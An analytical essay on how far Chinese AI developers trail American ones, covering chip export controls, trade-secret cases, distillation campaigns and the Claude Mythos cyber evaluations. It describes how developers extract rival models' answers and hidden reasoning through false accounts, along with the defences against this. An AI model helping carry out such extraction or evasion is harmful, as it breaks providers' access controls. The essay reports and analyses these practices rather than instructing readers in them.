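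In the most serious AI case so far, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. He was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies at the time. He pasted the material into a note-taking program, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

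Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring away employees to obtain source code and know-how about building data centres quickly. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did without showing any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

Both cases involved the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips, which OpenAI had barely described in its GPT-3 paper. That suggests companies value this engineering highly, but court cases are a biased sample because prosecutors and companies bring the ones they can prove. They can use computer logs to prove that an engineer copied a file, but they have no record of which failed experiments she remembers, so most tacit knowledge never comes up in court.

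Employers in other places can delay a move. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff not to work for up to a year. Rivals may catch up with even an important method within a year or two, so a year's wait removes much of the value of knowing a former employer's latest results but very little of the person's skill.

### Whether skilled people are enough

A good researcher is more valuable at a company with many chips because she can test more of her ideas there. EleutherAI's volunteers were capable but had too few chips to reproduce GPT-3. In 2025, Meta had the chips and was recruiting researchers. Zuckerberg said these recruits asked for as few people reporting to them and as many chips as possible.

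Compute also affects where people work. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories struggle to recruit researchers from the United States, partly because chip shortages leave them less freedom to experiment and partly because pay is roughly an eighth of what American laboratories offer. Guo's reported salary shows that a Chinese company will sometimes pay far more. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. But DeepSeek nearly matched o1, so its small size could just as easily be evidence of how much a few good people can do.

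The researchers who left Google DeepMind and OpenAI for China joined ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which already had large computing operations. Yang started a new company but raised more than a billion dollars for it. None of these cases shows a recruit bringing a frontier capability to an organisation without much compute. Tencent had both the recruit and the compute, and it was still behind OpenAI four months after announcing Yao's appointment. DeepSeek had the chips to train a strong base model, and it built R1 with a team with almost no experience working in the United States.

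## Limits on chips and on copying from models, 2022–2026

American officials can do little about where Chinese researchers choose to work. Since October 2022, they have instead restricted the chips that Chinese developers can use. More recently, American companies have tried to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. If Chinese progress slows after developers lose some of their access to chips or model answers, and nothing else explains the slowdown, then that access was contributing to their progress.

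### Why chips matter before the final training run

A developer needs compute for the final training run and for the experiments that show what to train. Suppose a laboratory has 30 units of compute and, in line with Cottier's rough estimate, uses ten for the final run and 20 for experiments. If it loses half its chips but keeps the final run the same size, its compute for experiments falls by three quarters, to five units.

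The laboratory's next model may still be good, because researchers have already done most of the experiments behind it. The model after that is more likely to be worse. A chip rule can therefore take a year or more to have its full effect, so a strong Chinese model released soon after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule has failed.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a loop in which more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Anthropic wants stricter controls, so it has an interest in this argument. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the largest improvements in method helped most at large scale, where a laboratory short of chips can't easily test them.

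### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Falling costs seem to favour followers, but Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show why leaders can stay ahead anyway. They write a model's performance $p$ as a function of the money $i$ spent on training compute:

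$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ converts dollars into arithmetic operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while $f_a$ converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. The access effect of these improvements is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model each year.

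Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed for a given accuracy in classifying images halved every nine months. Together, these trends make training about 3.6 times as efficient each year. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion today and three developers never change their budgets. The table shows what each budget buys, measured by what the same model would cost today.

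| | Leader, $1 billion | Follower, $100 million | University group, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 million |
| After 22 months | $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| After 65 months | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The follower gets the capability after 22 months and the university group after nearly five and a half years. By the time the follower has it, the leader can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The follower stays 22 months behind as long as the budgets stay fixed. If the leader triples its budget, the lag grows to about 32 months.

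The example assumes that everyone has the same methods and can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that neither assumption is quite true. Leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods, which lengthens the lag, but others can shorten it by downloading or stealing a leader's weights. Followers also catch up when extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so hardly anyone would pay for a more accurate program.

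The measured lag between the United States and China is much shorter than the simple version of the model predicts. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, but the lag between the two countries' best models at about six and a half months. If efficiency improves 3.6-fold a year, a 16-fold difference in compute should produce a lag of about 26 months. If methods alone improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and chips improve at the same rate as before, the lag should still be about 13 months. A lag of six and a half months would require efficiency to improve about 170-fold a year.

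Part of the discrepancy may come from using national totals. Much of America's compute serves customers, and 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Chinese companies probably have fewer paying customers, so they may be able to use a larger share of their chips for training. The ratio of 16 is also uncertain. Anthropic cites a study that puts the American advantage at about 11 to one if the United States tightens its controls. Tighter controls should raise the ratio, yet this estimate is below 16, so the two estimates must count different things. But a discrepancy this large suggests that Chinese developers also had another source of help, and copying from American models is an obvious candidate.

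### Four years of chip controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been expanding its controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter rules, with reversals along the way.

In October 2023, BIS barred companies from exporting the chips to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule didn't expressly cover renting. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent time on them in Malaysia. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced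 AI Chips* (2026).

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to control remote access, 369 to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May 2026.

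BIS then acted without Congress, issuing *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in the United States.

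BIS drew the line at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 counts for 15,832, so the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 757 chips of similar speed. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which dates from late 2024, without putting the data centre it rents from over the threshold, provided the data centre had no other Chinese customers. It could not train anything near the current frontier. Nor could it avoid the limit by splitting a run across several small data centres, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

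The rule's text does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, according to National Law Review. BIS also exempted systems that recommend products or posts. Operators that were already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will decide case by case, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on how many licences BIS grants.

BIS now says that large-scale renting has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice.

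### Smuggled, rented and domestic chips

Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites reports from the US government and the press that DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on banned American chips. Nobody has audited either the total amount of smuggled hardware or DeepSeek's disputed chip stock.

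Rented chips are easier to count because data centres are large and financed by lenders. In The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, the investment firm Natixis cites an estimate that overseas rentals make up 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027. About two thirds of this rental demand goes to South-east Asia. Natixis estimates that China-linked companies account for 32 per cent of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Little is public about who uses these data centres, and the share would be 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese.

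The formula from the earlier example gives a rough estimate of how much rented chips reduce China's lag. If China lost 23 per cent of its compute without replacing any, the lag would grow by about two and a half months, assuming efficiency improves 3.6-fold a year, or by a little over one month at Epoch AI's faster rate. These estimates are probably too low for a company that trains its largest models abroad, because it would lose the chips it uses for training.

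Huawei offers the main domestic alternative. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. American controls prevent SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, from obtaining the best manufacturing equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 35,000 trillion or more. Chinese companies can partly compensate by using more chips, but only if SMIC can make them.

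### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a rival's model first writes questions, perhaps millions, about the skills its own model lacks. It sends them through ordinary customer accounts or, if the rival has banned it, through false ones. Then it discards the bad answers. A program can do this for maths and code by checking the result or running the code.

The developer trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers that remain. For a question $x$ and an answer made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training reduces

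$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to each token of the rival's answer, after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one to which it gives 0.9 adds only 0.11. As the total falls, the student becomes more likely to answer as the rival's model would.

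A developer can also use the stronger model to correct its own model's answers. SBS's *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a Korean summary of reporting by the American technology site The Information, describes one Chinese company that does this. The company puts the same question to its own model and an American one, then asks the American model to find faults in the Chinese model's answer and suggest corrections. It repeats the process to improve its model's answers.

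Distillation transfers skills that are visible in text, such as how to set out a proof, plan a piece of software or decide when to search the web. It works best when the student model is trained on the reasoning behind the answer, as DeepSeek found when it trained a smaller model on reasoning from R1.

But the student needs a good base model to begin with, and distillation is a poor way to get one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected distillation campaigns. Even if each contained 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would amount to about 1 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. But 200 million is about 250 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used in the later training of R1, so copying on this scale could do a lot to refine an existing model.

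A model's answers also don't reveal the leader's failed experiments, its training data or how it keeps thousands of chips running. A follower can't question a model until it gets access, so a developer that relied entirely on distillation could shorten its lag but never take the lead.

### The accusations and the denials

Anthropic attributed the 200 million exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful released model.

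On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory stating that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". The agencies accused Chinese firms of using unauthorised access to obtain capabilities that the American companies had restricted. In The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explained that distillation itself is standard practice in the industry. She called the allegations contested, but thought Washington was discovering that a model's outputs could be a form of technology transfer.

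Beijing rejected the claims, called distillation common and accused the United States of wanting a monopoly on AI. China's commerce ministry had already said in July that the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and that American companies distilled Chinese models too, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026). Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to its design.

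Moonshot's denial doesn't rule out copying, because a better design could explain most of K3's improvement even if Moonshot had also collected millions of answers from Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic base their accusations on suspicious traffic in their own records. Outsiders can't check those records, and the records don't show how much the answers improved anyone's model.

GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports that Reuters journalists examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models were learning from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. This makes it hard to believe that the practice was rare, but it doesn't show how much difference the copying made.

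### How well the new defences work

SBS reports that, according to Chinese developers, American models now give shallower answers to questions that look like attempts at distillation, or pass them to a weaker model. Some of OpenAI's models give worse answers to an account that asks too many questions in an hour. A researcher at a Chinese AI company thought recent American models used slightly unusual words, leaving a statistical fingerprint in any model trained on their answers.

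OpenAI tested its defences by trying to extract hidden reasoning from its own models. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its older protections, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, announced on 20 November. The success rate for extracting the reasoning behind the request in progress fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. Anthropic said in October that, on preliminary evidence, its new measures had cut the data taken from Claude without permission by about 90 to 99 per cent.

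These are the companies' own tests and estimates, and a determined attacker may find methods that OpenAI's testers did not. But a researcher at a large Chinese technology company gave a similar account to the Chinese outlet 36Kr. According to unwire.hk, he said that getting useful data might now take ten attempts, where it once took one.

Many Chinese developers have also been turning to Google's models for distillation, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A person familiar with Moonshot's work said the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's latest releases. A follower that loses access to two frontier models can use a third if it is nearly as good, so how much followers can copy depends largely on the least protected of the leading models.

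### Where the nine months came from

In late November 2026 several outlets reported that chip rules and defences against copying were delaying Chinese models, and that the lag might grow to nine months. Most of these stories came from two reports, both based largely on unnamed sources. The Information published the first on 25 November, and SBS summarised it. Reuters published the second a day later, and The Business Times carried it as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

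| Claim | Who made it | Condition attached | Carried by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is late | Two people familiar with the matter | None | The Business Times |
| GLM-5.5 may slip to early 2027 or later | One of those people | Effect of the new rental rule | The Business Times |
| Moonshot's major releases may come 12 months or more apart, instead of six | One person who knows its operations | Moonshot loses all overseas compute | The Business Times |
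| The lag may grow from 3–6 months to nine | One source, passing on an estimate made inside DeepSeek | Distillation of American models becomes impossible | SBS |

Only the first of these claims is about something that had already happened. GLM-5.5 was due in November, but Zhipu had not released it by the 26th. One person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The rental rule can't have caused much of it, since BIS announced the rule in the middle of the month and existing operators had until February to get a licence. Another possible explanation is the model's size. It has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model on which Zhipu built GLM-5.4, which came out that same week, and bigger models are harder to train.

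Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, K4 would not have been due until about January 2027, so Moonshot had not yet missed a release. The person's estimate of mid-2027 was a worst-case forecast. Meanwhile, Moonshot was looking for computing power in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers.

The nine-month figure is weaker still, because it comes from one unnamed source describing someone else's estimate, and nobody has published the method behind it. It was an estimate of what would happen if distillation stopped completely, and it did not cover limits on chips. Tom's Hardware then combined The Information's account with Reuters's story and a Bloomberg report on data centres. Its headline put the possible nine-month gap next to export controls, chips and the distillation crackdown, although the article later linked the number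 to distillation alone. Someone who read only the headline would have thought nine months was the expected effect of all of these together.

DeepSeek's staff presumably know better than outsiders how much they rely on distillation, so the estimate deserves some weight. The report supports the view that a complete block would set Chinese developers back three to six months. But distillation had not stopped, since developers were turning to Gemini, so the report doesn't show that they had already lost that time.

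VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (3 December 2026) repeated Reuters's claims about Zhipu and Moonshot, so it doesn't confirm them independently. It mainly added named analysts' views on which restriction would affect which kind of release.

### Telling the effect of chips from the effect of copying

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would have an effect sooner than limits on renting chips, and that they would affect "post-training for intermediary model releases". He expected the rental limits to matter most for pretraining, the long first stage that builds a new base model. If he is right, less copying should first weaken or delay updates to existing models, while a lack of chips should delay flagship models.

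Comparing the companies can also help show whether limits on chips or on copying matter more. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If limits on chips matter more, Moonshot's and Alibaba's new base models should fall behind the others' after February 2027. If limits on copying matter more, updates should slow at every company that had relied on copying, wherever its chips are.

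This comparison is harder to make because OpenAI announced its strongest defences one day after the rental rule took effect, and because some of the rule's effects came before the February deadline. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries. VietNamNet's *Hàng loạt dự án trung tâm dữ liệu Đông Nam Á* reports that lenders froze a $480 million loan to a cloud company in Singapore.

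There would be a cleaner test of copying if Google protected its models as well as its rivals do. If updates to Chinese models then slowed while the supply of chips stayed the same, reduced copying would be the likely reason. BIS's licensing decisions could provide a similar test for chips if BIS let some developers keep their data centres and cut off others.

For now, the only way to compare the two is to convert both into compute. At the rates used above, making up for a delay of three to six months would take between 1.4 and about 4 times as much compute, while making up for the loss of every rented chip would take 1.3 times as much. On these figures, copying is worth at least as much to Chinese developers as renting chips. A worker in China's AI data industry went further, telling 36Kr that the defences against distillation might hurt Chinese models more than the limits on chips. But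 the compute comparison relies on a second-hand estimate from DeepSeek and a national average, so it could easily be wrong for any one company. It also leaves out the chips that earlier controls kept from China.

The effects of limiting chips and limiting copying may not be separable. A laboratory needs chips to train on the answers it collects from other models, and good answers save it experiments it would otherwise run on those chips. Losing both could slow it more than the sum of the two separate losses.

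### Whether controls create stronger rivals

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity pushes Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently and gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have. Some evidence supports the first point. DeepSeek trained V3 cheaply on chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models three or four times its size.

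However, efficiency alone doesn't close a gap in compute, because of what Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. When DeepSeek publishes a better method, an American laboratory with more chips can use it to build a better model. A Chinese developer gains on the leaders only if it keeps the method to itself. Such secrecy may become more common, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private.

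Domestic chips are a stronger argument because American companies gain nothing from a better Huawei factory. After the November rule, the head of the Chinese AI company MiniMax told his staff that the company would adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that domestic chips would support all of its training. DeepSeek has been moving its software from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's.

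Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and still can't make enough good ones. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. But subsidies could not make Chinese AI companies give up Nvidia while its chips were better and easy to get. The controls have given these companies a reason to provide help that Huawei can't buy, by testing its hardware on real training runs and reporting the faults.

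The same argument applies to limits on copying. An anonymous X user, responding to the 36Kr article, suggested that some Chinese teams had spent so much on distillation that they neglected their own research, and noticed only when American companies blocked them. The user also claimed that many Chinese maths PhDs and competition winners sold their expertise to American data companies, which paid better. If Chinese developers have to start paying for that work, they could get better data of their own.

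Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, but the move to domestic hardware could later make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. He thinks the real benchmark will be the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain a long training run. Hardware failures had repeatedly interrupted Meta's training of OPT-175B, even on Nvidia's chips.

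## Claude Mythos and how long a withheld capability stayed ahead

The nine-month estimate for Chinese models was second-hand, but government testers have published their own measurements of the lag in cybersecurity. They had a clear lead to measure from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to sell it to the public.

Most of those skills involve vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker can use. An exploit is a working way of using one, and a patch is the repair. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Mythos and Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so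 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

### Who got access, and what stayed secret

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out who could use the model. The company named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use but restricted the model to cybersecurity work. Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before other developers had models as capable. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

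Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos since 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). An outsider assessing Anthropic in March would therefore have rated it one model too low, a mistake that DeepMind's silence about Gopher had also encouraged.

The announcement did not reveal how to build such a model. The system card's section on training mentions web pages, public and private datasets and text written by other models, followed by "substantial post-training", but gives no model size, amount of compute or training method. Anthropic also withheld details of most of the vulnerabilities, because more than 99 per cent had no patch yet.

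Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes for some of the vulnerabilities they kept secret. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Few people or organizations with a secret have given outsiders a way to check their claims later.

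Although there were reasons to doubt Anthropic's claims about Mythos, outsiders had already checked some of them. Maintainers had confirmed and repaired some of the flaws, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a British government body had run its own tests of the model. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's new model is so scarily powerful it won't be released* described the suspicion that AI companies talk up a model's dangers to advertise its power. It noted that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, when several of Anthropic's founders worked there.

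### Three finishes in ten

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. One test simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

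Anthropic's lead on this test was brief. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished 3 of 10 attempts. By then AISI had received a newer version of Mythos, which finished 6 of 10.

Ten attempts per model are too few to show with much confidence that a model with 6 finishes is better than one with 3. If both models had a 45 per cent chance of finishing each attempt, they would still differ by at least three finishes in about a quarter of such tests. Results on a second simulated network are better evidence that Anthropic was still ahead. The newer Mythos finished that network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

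No one was defending either network, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Why OpenAI probably didn't copy Mythos

OpenAI had little time to copy Mythos. AISI dates the jump in ability for both Mythos and GPT-5.5 to April, the month in which Anthropic announced Mythos, so OpenAI would have had to get access to the model and distil it within weeks. OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic named, and Anthropic had published no method. News of Mythos had leaked before the announcement. OpenAI might have released GPT-5.5 sooner because of the leak, but the leak could hardly have helped OpenAI create it.

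Carlini and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. They attribute Mythos's skill at attacking software, for which they did not specifically train it, to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Every leading developer was pursuing those improvements. If hacking ability comes with them, two companies at about the same stage will reach it at about the same time without either needing a secret about hacking.

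AISI's records fit this explanation fairly well. AISI measures the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both considerably exceeded that trend, which is more likely if they shared a cause than if each company had found its own technique.

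However, researchers move between the two companies and read the same papers, so some of what the companies had in common may have passed from one to the other well before 2026.

### How far behind the open-weight models were

OpenAI, like Anthropic, controls who uses its models and can block dangerous requests, so its success did not make the capability freely available. Nobody has that control over a model once its developer has published the weights. The date when an open-weight model reaches the same level therefore matters more to people defending computer networks.

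In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI matched each open model to the closed model it most resembled and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

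The range makes V4-Pro look better than it is. It matched a model five months older on the short tasks, but on the 32-step network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was released.

The trend in task length gives some idea of what such a lag means. If the length doubles every $d$ months, a leader who is $L$ months ahead can handle tasks longer by a factor of

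$$2^{L/d}$$

With $d = 4.7$, a 4-month lag gives a factor of 1.8, and a 7-month lag gives 2.8. The follower can do much of what the leader can, but fails more often on long operations.

AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the April jump, since GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had caught up only with models from before the jump. The first evidence on how soon that might happen came later in July from Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August, found that K3 finished the 32-step network once in ten attempts.

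| Model | Results published | Attempts finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | July | none reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. K3's average across all ten attempts was slightly above that of Opus 4.6, a model five months older, and by then the best American models were averaging 28.5 steps. Going by its single finish, a rival whose weights were about to become public had reached Mythos's level in those 100 days, but the average is more informative because it uses every attempt.

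K3 was much further behind on a test of writing exploits for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. It scored 32 per cent, against an average of about 76 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious result, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

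OpenAI took weeks to match Anthropic's April result on the simulated network, while the best open-weight model had not matched it on average after three months. These intervals are measured between public dates, but Anthropic had Mythos for six weeks before announcing it, and a Chinese company may also have a better model than the ones it has released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought this was quite possible and called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise, though he offered no evidence of such a model.

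### The Five Eyes warning

ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) records a joint warning issued on 22 June by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

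The forecast is hard to score because the agencies gave no probability and did not define what would count as a transformation. They told organisations to install patches faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, limit who can reach important systems and rehearse for a break-in. The agencies acknowledged that none of this was new, but the advice is sound because an organisation that follows it will be better off even if the timeline proves wrong. The same cannot be said of the cybernetics programme Ford wanted or the military expert systems that DARPA promised Congress.

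In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, unnamed officials said the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the agencies' urgency. Axios reported that these models had narrowed the gap with American models faster than intelligence agencies expected. The statement itself doesn't mention China, Japan or any particular model.

If that is right, the agencies expected rivals to take longer than they did, as the CIA did with the Soviet bomb. Schlesinger made the opposite mistake in 1962, when he expected too much of a rival's programme. Nobody has published the agencies' forecast, so the size of any error is unknown. Not every official body shared their view. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported in early June that AISI expected open models to soon gain abilities like those of Mythos.

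The Japanese example is also weaker than it sounds. Fugu Ultra, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, switches between other developers' publicly available models, and the claim that it can perform as well as Mythos is Sakana's own. Sakana has found a clever way to use American models, but it would lose much of that ability if their owners cut off its access.

AISI's estimates are a better-documented case of underestimation. In November 2025 it thought that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised that to 4.7 months, and within weeks two models had beaten the new trend as well. These estimates were about frontier models, but errors in them also affect any forecast of when followers will reach a given capability. Suppose officials want to know when an open-weight model will handle tasks eight times as long as today's best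 model can. The frontier must double three times, and open-weight models must then catch up. If they lag by six months, officials would expect such a model in 30 months at the slower rate and in about 20 at the faster one. Followers can therefore reach a capability much earlier than expected even if their lag behind the leader stays the same.

Earlier in June the US Commerce Department had placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. The shutdown could leave foreign developers with less to copy, but it could not stop them from building their own models, and it also took the models away from American defenders. By October Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals it had vetted.

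### What a few months are worth to defenders and attackers

In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other developers would have models comparable to Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. The value of Anthropic's lead depended on how many flaws people could repair before those developers caught up.

By that date the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Fixing them all in five months would take more than 2,000 repairs a month, and new flaws were still being found. Anthropic now described checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. It had human experts confirm the most serious findings before reporting them, to avoid overwhelming the software's maintainers. Mythos could also write patches, but someone still had to review them.

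Anthropic allows about as much time for repairs as the lead itself may last, so a slow repair could use up most of the head start. It promised to publish the details behind its hashes within 135 days of reporting a flaw. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that deadline fell on 20 August. If open-weight models trailed Mythos by the 4 to 7 months AISI measured for earlier models, they would match it between early August and early November.

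A patch also protects only the people who install it. Companies often test patches first in case they crash something, and many have to shut systems down to apply them. Most attacks already use known flaws that the victim has not patched. AI makes this delay more dangerous because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and a capable model can help attackers turn that information into an exploit. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos produced working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Once attackers have a similar model, an organisation that takes a month to update may be worse off because of some of its suppliers' patches.

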